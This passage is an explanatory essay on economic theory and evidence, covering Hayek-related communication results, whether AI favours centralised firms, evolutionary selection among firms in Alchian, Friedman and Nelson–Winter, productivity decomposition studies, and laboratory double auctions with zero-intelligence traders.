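Leonid Hurwicz began a line of work that made part of Hayek's claim precise. Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter in 1974, and James Jordan in 1982, studied economies in which *N* traders exchange *L* goods that already exist, and each trader knows only their own tastes and possessions. They asked how many numbers the traders must communicate to confirm that they have reached an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

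In a competitive market, they need the prices and the trades. One good can serve as money, which leaves *L* − 1 prices. Each trader states how much of *L* − 1 goods they want to buy or sell, and the amount of money they pay or receive follows from the prices. The last trader need not state anything, because total purchases must equal total sales. The count is therefore

(*L* − 1) + (*N* − 1)(*L* − 1) = *N*(*L* − 1).

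A market with 1,000 traders and 100 goods has 99 prices and 999 × 99 = 98,901 quantities, a total of 99,000 numbers. Suppose the traders instead described their tastes to a central office. Even a simplified description, recording how much a person likes each good and how well each good goes with every other, would take 5,150 numbers per person, or more than five million in total. Real tastes may be too complicated to describe this way.

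No comparable method can use fewer than 99,000 numbers. The proof uses people with tastes so simple that 99 numbers describe each person's. Suppose two groups of such people, with different tastes, could confirm the same outcome with the same messages. Since each person answers only from their own tastes, any mixture of people from the two groups would accept those messages too, so the outcome would have to be efficient for every mixture. No outcome is efficient for all of them, so groups with different tastes must send different messages. The proof also rules out packing many numbers into one very long one. Jordan added that, among methods that leave nobody worse off than if they had not traded, only the competitive one achieves the minimum.

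The result requires strong assumptions. Traders must answer honestly even when lying would benefit them, one person's consumption must not affect anyone else, and tastes must be well behaved, for instance in that people prefer some variety to extremes. The count covers confirming an outcome but not searching for it, which might take many rounds. The goods are also fixed from the start, so the result concerns only allocation, and nobody in this economy can propose a new product.

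This result also supports Hayek's side of the debate less than it seems to, because Lange's board would announce the same 99 prices and receive the same quantities in reply. The theorem is a reason to use prices instead of detailed reports, but the prices need not come from private owners.

### Whether AI reopens the case

A modern computer can easily handle five million numbers. The remaining part of Hayek's argument is that people cannot put much of what they know into a report, and that no office could make sense of all the reports if they did. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that sufficiently powerful AI would weaken both obstacles.

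In a business such as a café chain, either headquarters or the local managers can own the cafés. Contracts cannot cover everything a manager might do to improve a café, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, so ownership affects how much effort people make. A manager who owns her café could carry on alone if negotiations with headquarters broke down, so she can bargain for more of what her effort produces. If headquarters owns the cafés, it can make them work together.

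Two quantities settle the comparison. The first, λ (lambda), is the factor by which joint direction of the cafés multiplies the value of extra effort. The other, α (alpha), is the share of that value that a manager could still realise without headquarters. A standard rule for dividing gains between partners gives the manager an incentive proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers, leaving aside a part that is the same in both cases. Headquarters always has at least as much incentive when it is the owner. Central ownership is therefore certain to produce more in total if

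λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, joint direction has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Hayek's objection applies when only the manager knows what her customers want. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a café without its manager's cooperation, so the benefit of joint direction no longer affects the bargaining, and it is always better for managers to own the cafés. AI could change this by codifying tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but can't easily write down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that a shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, whereas Walmart can now learn such things from its sales data. Once headquarters can acquire this knowledge, the condition above applies again.

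AI can also increase the amount of information that headquarters is able to process. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can handle only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and the same α of 0.2, joint direction would have to make effort twelve times as valuable if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but only about 1.2 times as valuable if it can handle all 100.

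Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, industries in which a few firms make more of the sales, and less freedom for local managers. They cite Mrs. Fields Cookies as early evidence. In the 1980s, its headquarters used a computer system to tell shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers made less than 15 per cent of sales in the 1970s and make over 40 per cent today. Across American private industry, the equivalent share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that invest more in information technology have grown larger.

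Almost all of this happened before the AI in question existed, so it shows at most that cheaper computing has favoured large firms. Concentration also has other causes, such as the private-equity takeovers of small businesses that the paper describes. In the one case where an AI system made a shop's decisions, a trial by the AI company Anthropic, the shop lost money and the AI made some absurd choices. A large retailer is also still in the position of Mises's state-owned company, since it buys from suppliers and competes for customers at prices it does not set alone.

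In a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise decisions but argues that it could equally decentralise them. In a café chain, headquarters staff who understand marketing and supply hold much of the tacit knowledge, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI makes know-how easy to transfer, café owners may acquire the skills of headquarters and no longer need it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that this is possible, but think headquarters keeps the advantage where cafés gain a lot from coordination. Goldfarb answers that Shopify and Amazon's marketplace coordinate very large numbers of sellers who still make their own business decisions.

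He also cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge, and survey data showing that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. His case depends on access remaining wide, which is more likely if several companies offer competing models, as they did in December 2026. The evidence doesn't show which view is right. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that one person with AI could run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig read this as centralisation, while Goldfarb reads it as decentralisation.

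Goldfarb has doubts, too, about using a model of one firm to draw conclusions about Hayek and socialism. The model also assumes that the useful knowledge already exists in some manager's head. Hayek pointed out in 1937 that people learn some facts only by carrying out a plan, and he made this the centre of his 1968 lecture on competition. Until a baker puts olive bread on the shelf at a price, there may be no fact about how many people in the town would buy it again. The customers don't know either, so an AI system that had read every message they ever wrote could predict the answer well but could not look it up. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves accept that local decisions may have the advantage in periods of innovation and uncertainty.

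A central owner can also run trials. A chain with 500 bakeries could put olive bread in ten of them and know within a month whether it sold, probably at less risk than a newcomer who stakes a whole business on it. But it would try only the breads that managers at one headquarters thought worth trying, and if they dismissed olive bread, nobody would find out whether customers wanted it. In Kerber and Saam's simulations, firms learned faster when there were more of them, each making its own changes. A chain could try to reproduce that variety by paying for experiments that its own managers or AI expected to fail.

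## Selection among firms, from 1950

Separate firms differ without anyone planning it, and if they differ enough, a few will make the right choices, whatever their reasons. The American economist Armen Alchian based a theory of business success on this observation.

### Success without foresight

Economists had usually assumed that a firm chooses whatever brings the most profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that nobody can follow this rule when the future is uncertain, because each action can have a range of results. A baker, for example, might choose between opening a second shop, which will bring anything from a loss of €40,000 to a profit of €100,000, and buying a new oven, which will bring a profit of between €10,000 and €20,000. The shop looks better on average, but the oven may well earn more. The baker can prefer one range to the other,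 but neither range is a maximum profit.

Alchian suggested looking at firms' results instead of their intentions. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, however they made their decisions. Like Simon later, he saw that survivors don't need the largest possible profit and only have to do better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing.

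He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by car, each picking a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict that, after a while, all the cars still moving will be on it. An observer might call their drivers wise, although they were only lucky. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, some of the stranded cars there can start again, and the traffic pattern changes without any driver choosing a new route.

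The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose one kind of bakery makes 1,000 loaves a day with ten workers and €500 of other costs, and another kind makes the same number with six workers and €900 of other costs. If a worker costs €100 a day, both spend €1,500. If wages rise to €120, the first spends €1,700 and the second €1,620, so the second can undercut the first by eight cents a loaf. Every owner surveyed might truthfully say that the wage rise had not changed how many people they employed. The trade would still use fewer workers per loaf, because more bakeries of the second kind would survive.

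Selection works this way only if bakeries of the second kind already exist. Alchian distinguished the chance that somebody tries a way of working from the chance that it then survives. In his example, if none of the travellers had taken the road with petrol, they would all have stopped.

A long life does not prove that a firm was well run. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the score is even again. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen would be playing after a thousand. (The standard formula gives about 80 and 8.) These pairs last by luck alone. A bakery's hundredth anniversary is therefore weak evidence of good management unless we know how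 many of the bakeries that opened at the same time have closed.

Alchian thought businesspeople act with purpose, but he first left purpose out of his theory to see what selection could do alone. He then added imitation and trial and error. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which may be why so many use the same customary mark-ups. Some copy badly and stumble on something better. Firms also experiment, but he doubted that this would lead any one firm to the best course of action. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to come down to reach the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, a firm also can't tell whether its results improved because of what it did.

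### Friedman's inference

In an essay on economic method, Milton Friedman (1953) drew the stronger conclusion that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profit. Critics had complained that businesspeople do not and cannot make the calculations that economic theory ascribes to them. Friedman replied that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. He expected the assumption of profit maximisation to predict well because a firm gains resources and expands when it happens to act as an informed profit maximiser would, even out of habit or by chance, and loses resources otherwise.

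*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, points out that Alchian had claimed less than Friedman. In Alchian's race, the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf, whereas Friedman's argument requires the winner to run about as fast as anyone can.

Sidney Winter examined the argument in his Yale dissertation, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). His central question was what a firm has to pass on from one year to the next for selection to work. Suppose a baker sets prices by whim. On Monday the price happens to be the best possible, and the bakery earns enough to buy another oven. On Tuesday the baker picks a different price. The bakery has grown, but Monday's pricing has not become more common. Selection can spread a way of behaving only if firms keep to it while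 they grow, so it can't work on truly random behaviour, which was one of Friedman's own examples.

Firms with fixed habits do pass something on, but a habit that maximises profit under some conditions may not do so under others. A baker who always charges €2 looks like a profit maximiser for as long as €2 is the best price. If flour becomes more expensive, a maximiser would raise the price and this baker would not. Selection may therefore favour the habit in one year and work against it in the next without ever favouring maximisation as such. Selection also depends on profitable firms wanting to grow, since a baker who spends all the profit instead of expanding takes no customers from competitors. Winter recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that, in his own models of an industry, Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman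 had not mentioned.

One such assumption is that no firm is large enough to affect its rivals. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that firms with market power can gain an advantage by hurting others more than themselves. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each makes its most profitable quantity given the other's output, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm makes 6 units instead, the price falls to 2, and that firm earns 12 while its rival earns 8. If survival depends on doing better than one's competitors, as Alchian thought, the firm that gave up profit is more likely to survive.

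### Why profit maximisers may fail first

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) presents a model in which firms that maximise profit are certain to fail eventually, while some firms that don't may last for ever.

Each firm's earnings vary at random, and the firm fails when its capital runs out. The owner decides how much money to keep in the firm and how much to pay out to investors. Maximising profit means maximising the expected total of these payouts, with later payouts counting for less.

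Money kept in a firm helps it grow and protects it against bad years. Each extra euro helps less as the reserve grows, so beyond a certain level it is worth more to investors than to the firm. A profit-maximising firm pays out everything above that level. Because its reserve is capped, a long enough run of losses will use it up, and given unlimited time such a run is certain to occur.

Suppose a firm has a 60 per cent chance each year of gaining €1 million and a 40 per cent chance of losing €1 million, and its owner keeps a reserve of at most €5 million. Five bad years in a row will always ruin it. The chance of this in any given five years is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, so the firm has at most a 36 per cent chance of lasting 500 years and almost no chance of lasting 5,000. A second firm has the same odds and starts with €5 million, but it pays out €100,000 a year, half its average earnings,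 and keeps the rest. Its reserve tends to grow, so bad years threaten it less and less, and it has roughly a two in three chance of never failing.

Investors would prefer a firm that maximises profit, but they may still put money into one that does not. Dutta and Radner assume that some firms are more productive than others. A very productive firm can match what investors could earn elsewhere without paying out all it could, and its owner can use the rest to build up reserves. If new firms of both kinds start every year, the number that will never fail keeps rising, while the maximisers keep dying out. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms will be non-maximisers. This would not happen in an economy where anybody could copy the best technology at once and without limit, because investors would never need to settle for less than the maximum and firms that did not maximise profit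 would get no money.

The theorem concerns a very long run in which technology never changes and nobody takes over a firm that is holding too much cash. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that takeovers could discipline such firms, though perhaps not fully, because takeovers are expensive. Survival also doesn't mean that a firm was better, since investors did better from the firms that failed. In *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) used a different model and found that selection does favour profit maximisers, but that the market still did not behave in the long run as it would have if every firm had maximised profit from the start. These opposite findings support Winter's point that Friedman's conclusion depends on details he left out.

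Selection can also go wrong when profits depend heavily on luck. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck lasts from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. The model resembles Borel's coin game, except that some players are skilled. The firms with the very best results are more likely to have been very lucky than very skilled, so selection comes to favour less skilled firms.

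### Nelson and Winter's model

Winter later developed a theory in which no firm maximises anything. He and Richard Nelson set it out in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Firms instead follow routines, which include management habits as well as production methods. A firm stores its knowledge in these routines and retains it by using them, as a pianist retains a skill by playing. Routines therefore give firms something to pass on as they grow. Friedman's argument depended on firms having such a trait but did not identify one.

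Nelson and Winter turned this into a computer model of an industry. The model's equations, from Winter's *Schumpeterian Competition in Alternative Technological Regimes* (1983), are as follows.

Each firm has an amount of capital, *K*, and a technique with a productivity of *A*, which is how much the firm makes with each unit of capital. Its output is therefore

*Q* = *A* × *K*.

The firms all sell the same product at the same price, *P*, which falls as their total output rises. Each unit of capital costs *c* a year to run, including a normal return for its owners. The firm also spends fixed amounts per unit of capital on research, *r*ₙ on innovation and *r*ₘ on imitation. It does not calculate whether these amounts are sensible. Its profit on each unit of capital is

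π = *P* × *A* − *c* − *r*ₙ − *r*ₘ.

Suppose two firms have 100 units of capital each. One makes 1 loaf per unit and the other makes 1.2, for a total of 220. Let the price be €242 divided by total output, which is €1.10. If each unit of capital costs €1 to run and five cents in research, the first firm earns five cents per unit and the second earns 27. If both spend their profits on new capital at €1 a unit, they will have 105 and 127 units the next year and make about 257 loaves, which lowers the price to 94 cents. The second firm then earns eight cents per unit and the first loses eleven. The first firm is as productive as before, but its rival's growth has pushed the price below its costs.

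The first firm may still save itself by finding a better technique. Each year, the probability that a firm's research produces anything is proportional to the total it spends on research. If €5 of research brings a 5 per cent chance, then a firm four times as large with the same habits spends €20 and has a 20 per cent chance. A firm that succeeds in imitation can adopt a technique that other firms in the industry are using, while one that succeeds in innovation gets a technique picked at random from a range of new ones.

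Nelson and Winter considered two kinds of industry. In a "science-based" one, the range of new techniques improves steadily because universities and public laboratories keep making discoveries, regardless of what the firms do. In a "cumulative" one, each firm builds on its own current technique. In both, each firm compares its present technique with any it has found and keeps the most productive one.

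That comparison is the main intelligence the model requires of a firm. The firm must recognise a better method when it has one, but it doesn't need to know which research will be profitable or what its rivals are planning. Kerber and Saam's bundle problem often makes better methods hard for real firms to recognise.

The last step is growth. A firm wants to invest more when the price is well above its costs and less when it already has a large share of the market. Its profits, and the loans they support, limit how much it can invest. Firms that shrink below a minimum size, or keep failing to cover their running costs, leave the industry. In the 1983 version, new firms can also enter, and existing firms can change their research habits. A firm whose results are at least as good as the industry average keeps its habits. One that does worse moves its research spending towards the industry average,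 with some random variation. This is close to Simon's satisficing, since firms look for something new only when they are dissatisfied.

### What the simulations reproduced

In an early version of their work, Nelson and Winter simulated the whole American economy, starting from conditions like those of 1909. They compared the results with the historical figures up to 1949 that the economist Robert Solow had used to study growth. Simulated output, wages and capital per worker all rose broadly as they had in reality. The equation that economists use to summarise how capital and labour produce output also fitted the simulated data very well, although no simulated firm used that equation or maximised anything. The equation's close fit to the real figures is therefore not evidence about whether real firms maximise profit or follow routines, because it is consistent with both theories.

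In *Forces Generating and Limiting Concentration under Schumpeterian Competition* (1978), Nelson and Winter used an industry model to study why a few firms come to dominate. In some runs, sixteen firms started with the same capital, technique and habits. Some were luckier in their research, earned more and grew. Because a larger firm has more chances of a discovery and can use each discovery on more capital, early luck tended to lead to further growth. Concentration was much higher when the potential for better techniques grew quickly and firms could not easily imitate one another, and much lower when large firms held back their investment.

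Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms innovate more. In these simulations, innovation also makes firms grow. If the biggest firms in an industry have the best techniques at a given time, that alone doesn't show whether size led to innovation or the reverse.

Other runs set innovators, which spent money on both innovation and imitation, against imitators, which spent it only on imitation. The imitators often did better because they could adopt successful techniques soon after the innovators did, without paying for the innovators' research, including its failures. If the imitators used their profits to expand aggressively, they could push the innovators into decline, along with the research that the imitators depended on. Innovators lasted longer when large firms held back from expanding.

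Imitation can make research unprofitable, a problem that Schumpeter thought patents and secrecy could ease, but Nelson and Winter's firms don't foresee it. In Aghion and Howitt's model, firms stop doing research because they calculate that it won't make money, whereas in Nelson and Winter's, the firms that do research shrink, so the industry does less of it even though no firm decides to cut back. The strength of this effect depends on the values chosen for the simulation, particularly the ease of imitation, which varies greatly among real industries.

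Winter's 1983 paper used the version with new entrants to compare Schumpeter's two accounts of who innovates. He argued that both can be right, but for different industries. Someone who starts a fried chicken business usually already has a very good recipe and wonders how to make money from it, rather than setting out to invent one. The supply of new firms with new ideas therefore depends on how many people outside the industry know enough to come up with one. If many do, and a single good idea is enough to run a business, newcomers will repeatedly displace established firms, as in Schumpeter's early work. If a product also depends on specialised skills that only established firms have, an outsider with one good idea can do little with it, and innovation becomes the routine work of large companies. Winter simulated one industry of each kind, and the results differed in many of the ways that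 Schumpeter's accounts do.

### The arithmetic of selection

Nelson and Winter's model combines the search for new techniques with the growth of firms that already have good ones. The replicator equation, which comes from mathematical biology, describes growth alone. Suppose that each firm *i* has a market share *s*ᵢ and an efficiency *E*ᵢ, and write *Ē* for the average efficiency of the industry, counting each firm in proportion to its share. Then

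rate of change of *s*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ × (*E*ᵢ − *Ē*).

Firms gain or lose market share depending on whether they are more or less efficient than average. The equation usually also includes a factor for how fast customers and capital move, which is set to 1 here.

Consider three firms with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and efficiencies of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The average is

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 1.09.

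The largest firm's efficiency is 0.09 below this average, so its share changes at a rate of 0.5 × (−0.09) = −0.045 a year. The middle firm gains 0.003 a year and the smallest gains 0.042. If these rates hold for a year, the new shares are 0.455, 0.303 and 0.242, and the average efficiency rises by 0.0129 to 1.1029, although no firm has become more efficient.

This number is the variance of the firms' efficiencies, a measure of how much they differ. To find it, take each firm's distance from the average, square it, and weight it by the firm's share:

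0.5 × 0.09² + 0.3 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.21² = 0.0129.

The rise in average efficiency equals the share-weighted variance of efficiency for any shares and efficiencies. The average rises by the sum of each firm's efficiency times its change in share, which is the sum of *s*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ × (*E*ᵢ − *Ē*). Subtracting *Ē* from the first *E*ᵢ doesn't change the sum, because the changes in share add up to zero. The sum then equals the sum of *s*ᵢ × (*E*ᵢ − *Ē*)², which is the variance. The statistician Ronald Fisher published a similar result for natural selection in 1930.

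Selection therefore works fastest when firms differ most, and it eventually reduces these differences. In the example, the variance rises slightly at first because the best firm is still small. After ten years the best firm has about 75 per cent of the market and the average efficiency is 1.24. After thirty years it has more than 99 per cent, the average is 1.299, and the yearly gain has fallen to about 0.0002. The average can never exceed 1.3, because selection cannot produce a firm better than the best existing one. Further improvement requires somebody to find a technique with an efficiency of 1.4, and firms in Nelson and Winter's model search for such techniques through research.

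The middle firm starts with an above-average efficiency of 1.1, but the average overtakes it in the first year, and the firm shrinks from then on.

In this equation, "efficiency" can only mean whatever makes a firm grow. If customers choose bakeries for their location, good locations will spread, along with any traits that happen to accompany them, such as an owner's bad bookkeeping or dislike of rye. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports a related finding by William Barnett. Large organisations often survive because their size gives them institutional protection rather than because they are strong competitors. He therefore predicted, and found, that large survivors put less competitive pressure on others than small ones that had survived without it.

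### How strongly real markets select

*What Determines Productivity?*, a 2011 survey by the economist Chad Syverson, reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Such gaps could persist because selection is slow to remove the least productive firms or because innovation keeps reopening the gaps. Measuring selection directly means following individual firms over time.

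In *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan used census records of American factories to divide growth in average productivity into four parts. The first comes from individual factories becoming more productive. The second comes from market share shifting towards factories that were already more productive than average, which is what the replicator equation describes. The third arises when the factories that improve also grow. The fourth comes from new factories being more productive than those that closed.

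Between 1977 and 1987, the productivity of American manufacturing rose by about 10 per cent. Improvements within factories accounted for 48 per cent of this rise, growth by factories that were also improving for 34 per cent, and entry and exit for 26 per cent. Factories that started out more productive, if anything, lost share to the others, which reduced the total by 8 per cent.

Judging by these figures, if each factory had been stuck with its own method, as in the replicator equation, the industry would have improved only through openings and closures. However, the 34 per cent is hard to classify. It comes from the growth of factories that were improving, which is a kind of selection but would not have happened without the improvement. If half of it is credited to selection and half to improvement, factories' own improvements account for 65 per cent of the total.

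Selection contributed far more to productivity growth in retailing. A 2006 study by the same three economists found that nearly all growth in sales per worker in American retailing in the 1990s came from new stores that were more productive than the ones they replaced. Many of the new stores, however, belonged to national chains, whose headquarters designed them and copied the design from town to town.

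### Productivity and profitability

These studies usually measure a factory's output by the value of its sales, because few factories report quantities. This mixes efficiency with price. Suppose two bakeries use the same amounts of flour, oven time and labour. One makes 1,000 loaves and sells them at €1 each. The other makes 900 and sells them at €1.20 because it is next to a railway station. The second appears more productive because its sales are €1,080 rather than €1,000, although it makes fewer loaves.

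Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson separated plants' efficiency from their prices in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). They studied American producers of eleven simple goods for which the census recorded physical quantities, including white bread, ice, sugar and ready-mixed concrete. Plants that made more from the same inputs tended to charge lower prices, so sales figures understated their efficiency. New plants were more efficient than older ones but charged less, so earlier studies had underestimated how much entry raises productivity.

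They also looked at which plants closed. Efficient plants were less likely to close, but so were plants that customers strongly preferred for other reasons, and these differences in demand mattered more for survival than efficiency did. The market selected for profitability, which depends only partly on productivity. This fits Alchian's original claim that realised profit decides who survives, whatever produced it, but not the stronger claim that the surviving firms make things best.

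If the bakery by the station survives only because nobody else can rent a shop there, other bakers can't learn anything useful from its success. It may still deserve to survive, because serving customers what they want is also an achievement.

Giovanni Dosi, Daniele Moschella and colleagues compared manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (2015). In all four countries, firms' own improvements contributed more to productivity growth than shifts in market share between them. Selection favored more productive firms, as expected, but only weakly. A firm's productivity relative to its rivals predicted its growth poorly. Changes in its productivity predicted growth better, but the two together still left most differences in growth unexplained.

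Selection also seems to have weakened in the United States. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), by Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues, investigated why American workers now move between growing and shrinking businesses less than they did in the 1980s. It found that businesses with high productivity for their industry still grew faster than others, but by a smaller margin than before. Productivity differences between businesses had widened, so growing similarity between businesses does not explain the decline.

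In the replicator equation, the yearly gain from selection equals the speed factor times the variance. If the variance rose by a fifth while the speed fell by half, the gain would be 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 of what it had been. Decker and his colleagues estimated that businesses' weaker response had held back productivity growth, though they called this evidence suggestive. Their data don't show why businesses respond less, but higher costs of hiring and firing or weaker competition could explain it.

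During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments kept alive many firms that would otherwise have failed. *Will Schumpeter Catch Covid-19?* (2021), by Mathieu Cros, Anne Epaulard and Philippe Martin, examined business failures in France. Because of public support, fewer firms failed in 2020 than in 2019, but low productivity and high debt predicted failure much as they had the year before.

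## Laboratory markets and the intelligence of traders, from 1962

Business records show which firms grew but not what each customer was willing to pay, so economists can't use them to tell how close a market came to the best possible outcome. In a laboratory, an economist can set every cost and valuation and work out the best outcome beforehand. Edward Chamberlin ran such an experiment in 1948, in which buyers and sellers met at random and haggled. Prices varied widely, and the traders missed some of the possible gains. In 1962 Vernon Smith made an important change by letting everybody see all the offers.

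### Smith's double auction

Smith used a double auction, in which buyers make bids and sellers make asks at the same time, and anyone can accept an offer at any moment. Under the usual laboratory rules, a new bid must be higher than the best existing bid, a new ask must be lower than the best existing ask, and everyone can see past prices.

The experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit is worth to them and each seller what a unit costs them. A buyer with a value of $3 who pays $2.20 keeps 80 cents. No trader learns anyone else's number, so the facts that determine the competitive price are dispersed among the traders.

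One of Smith's markets had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), which reuses this design for AI traders, sets buyers' values and sellers' costs from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Six buyers then have values of at least $2 and six sellers have costs of at most $2, so theory predicts six trades at $2. Duffy's *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (2006) reports that the first two prices among Smith's subjects were $1.70 and $1.80, and that the first period ended after only five trades, all below $2. Over the next four periods, prices and quantities moved steadily closer to the prediction. Other economists have since repeated the result many times, sometimes with only three to five traders on each side.

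In 1982 Smith gave the name "Hayek hypothesis" to the claim that private information and market rules are enough to produce competitive outcomes, and he argued that the experiments supported it. The experiments provide some of the measurements missing from Hayek's tin example, but only for a few people trading a single good in a room.

### Four buyers and four sellers

Suppose four bakers can each make one cake, at costs of €2, €4, €5 and €8, and four customers would pay at most €10, €9, €7 and €4. At a price of €6, three customers buy from three bakers. The total gain is what the cakes are worth to their buyers minus what they cost to make:

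(10 + 9 + 7) − (2 + 4 + 5) = 15.

No other set of trades produces more. Allocative efficiency is the gain that traders actually achieve divided by the largest possible gain, here 15.

If the €7 customer and the €5 baker never find each other, the gain is 13 and efficiency is 87 per cent. If the €4 customer buys a cake for €3 and the €7 customer goes without, the gain is 12, or 80 per cent. If all eight people trade, the gain is 30 − 19 = 11, or 73 per cent. All eight can trade without anyone losing money, for instance if the €4 customer buys from the €2 baker and the €10 customer buys from the €8 baker.

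Prices don't appear in these sums. If the €10 customer buys from the €2 baker, they gain €8 in total whether the price is €3 or €9. A market can therefore be efficient even if its prices are erratic.

### Traders that choose at random

In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that newspapers blamed the stock market crash of 1987 on computer trading. He doubted this and started a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded in a double auction by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. They found this difficult and asked him to enter a program too. He and Dan Gode wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code. Sellers asked for a random amount between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random amount between zero and their value. The program had no memory and did not try to maximise anything. When all 12 traders used it,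 efficiency was about 99 per cent, nearly the same as with human traders. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for an error and found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

They published the experiment as Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. They compared three kinds of trader under five sets of costs and values. The programs traded for 30 seconds and the human subjects, who were business students, for four minutes. Duffy gives the average efficiencies:

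| Traders | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random, free to trade at a loss | 78.3% |
| Random, never trading at a loss | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

Ladley's 2012 review, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, gives the efficiency of the unconstrained traders as about 90 per cent, but the rule against losses made a clear difference on either figure. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the double auction, whatever the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

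The cake market helps to explain these results. With enough time and no rule against losses, random traders would eventually trade everything, so all eight people would trade and efficiency would be 73 per cent. That figure is fairly high only because the least suitable customers value a cake at not much less than it costs the least suitable bakers to make one. If the last customer valued a cake at €1 and the last baker's cost were €20, the total gain would be negative.

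With the rule, each customer bids at random between zero and their own value. If all four bid once, the €4 customer makes the highest bid only about one time in forty, whereas without the rule each customer would do so one time in four. The customers who value the cakes most therefore tend to get them, although nobody intends this.

Sunder reports how much individual market rules contribute in the worst case. Suppose a seller has one cake that cost nothing. One customer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at β (beta), which is less than 1. Everyone bids once at random up to their own value, and the highest bid wins. In a large crowd somebody will bid almost β, so the first customer wins only by bidding more than that, which has a probability of 1 − β. If one of the others wins, the gain is only β. Expected efficiency is therefore

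(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β².

Efficiency is lowest, at 75 per cent, when β is one half, meaning that the other buyers value the good half as much as the top buyer does. If they value it much less, they rarely win it, and if they value it almost as much, little is lost when they do. Without a rule that the highest bid wins, efficiency could fall towards zero. Letting sellers compete as well raises the worst case to 81 per cent.

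Random traders also reproduce some behaviour that economists had explained by strategy. A price ceiling above the competitive price should make no difference, but it lowers prices in experiments with people. It also lowers them with random traders, because it cuts off their highest offers. Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Sunder later linked as many as ten markets in a chain, with random middlemen passing goods from producers to consumers. Efficiency stayed close to 100 per cent, but it fell in long chains when the middlemen could hold stocks.

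### How much intelligence the result assumes

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, first written in 2007, Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat dispute both of Gode and Sunder's main claims. They show that prices in the random markets do not settle down. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period, a measure of how much they vary, was typically 8.53, compared with 1.70 for experienced human traders and 1.74 for a program with a simple way of learning from past offers. They ask whether anyone would say that a wheat market had converged if buyers paid $624, $371 and $736 in turn, and the last one happened to pay close to the competitive price.

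The cake market shows why prices seem to converge. The first trade can happen at any price from €2 to €10. Customers with high values and bakers with low costs tend to trade early, and if only the €7 customer and the €5 baker remain, their price must lie between €5 and €7. The next day the whole range is open again, and the random programs, unlike human traders, do not remember yesterday's prices.

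This objection does not affect the efficiency figures, which do not depend on prices. But it matters for Hayek's argument, in which the price of tin guides people who know nothing about the mine. A cannery could learn little from a price that doubled and halved within a morning. Random traders can allocate goods among themselves without producing a price that is useful to anyone else.

Gjerstad and Shachat also objected to Gode and Sunder's description of the rule against losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A market can stop a customer with €20 from bidding €25, but it cannot stop her from paying €20 for a cake she values at €4, because nobody else knows what it is worth to her. She has to refuse such a deal herself, and economists call this individual rationality. Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter had already proved in 1975 that random offers lead to an efficient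 outcome under fairly general conditions if everyone refuses to trade at a loss.

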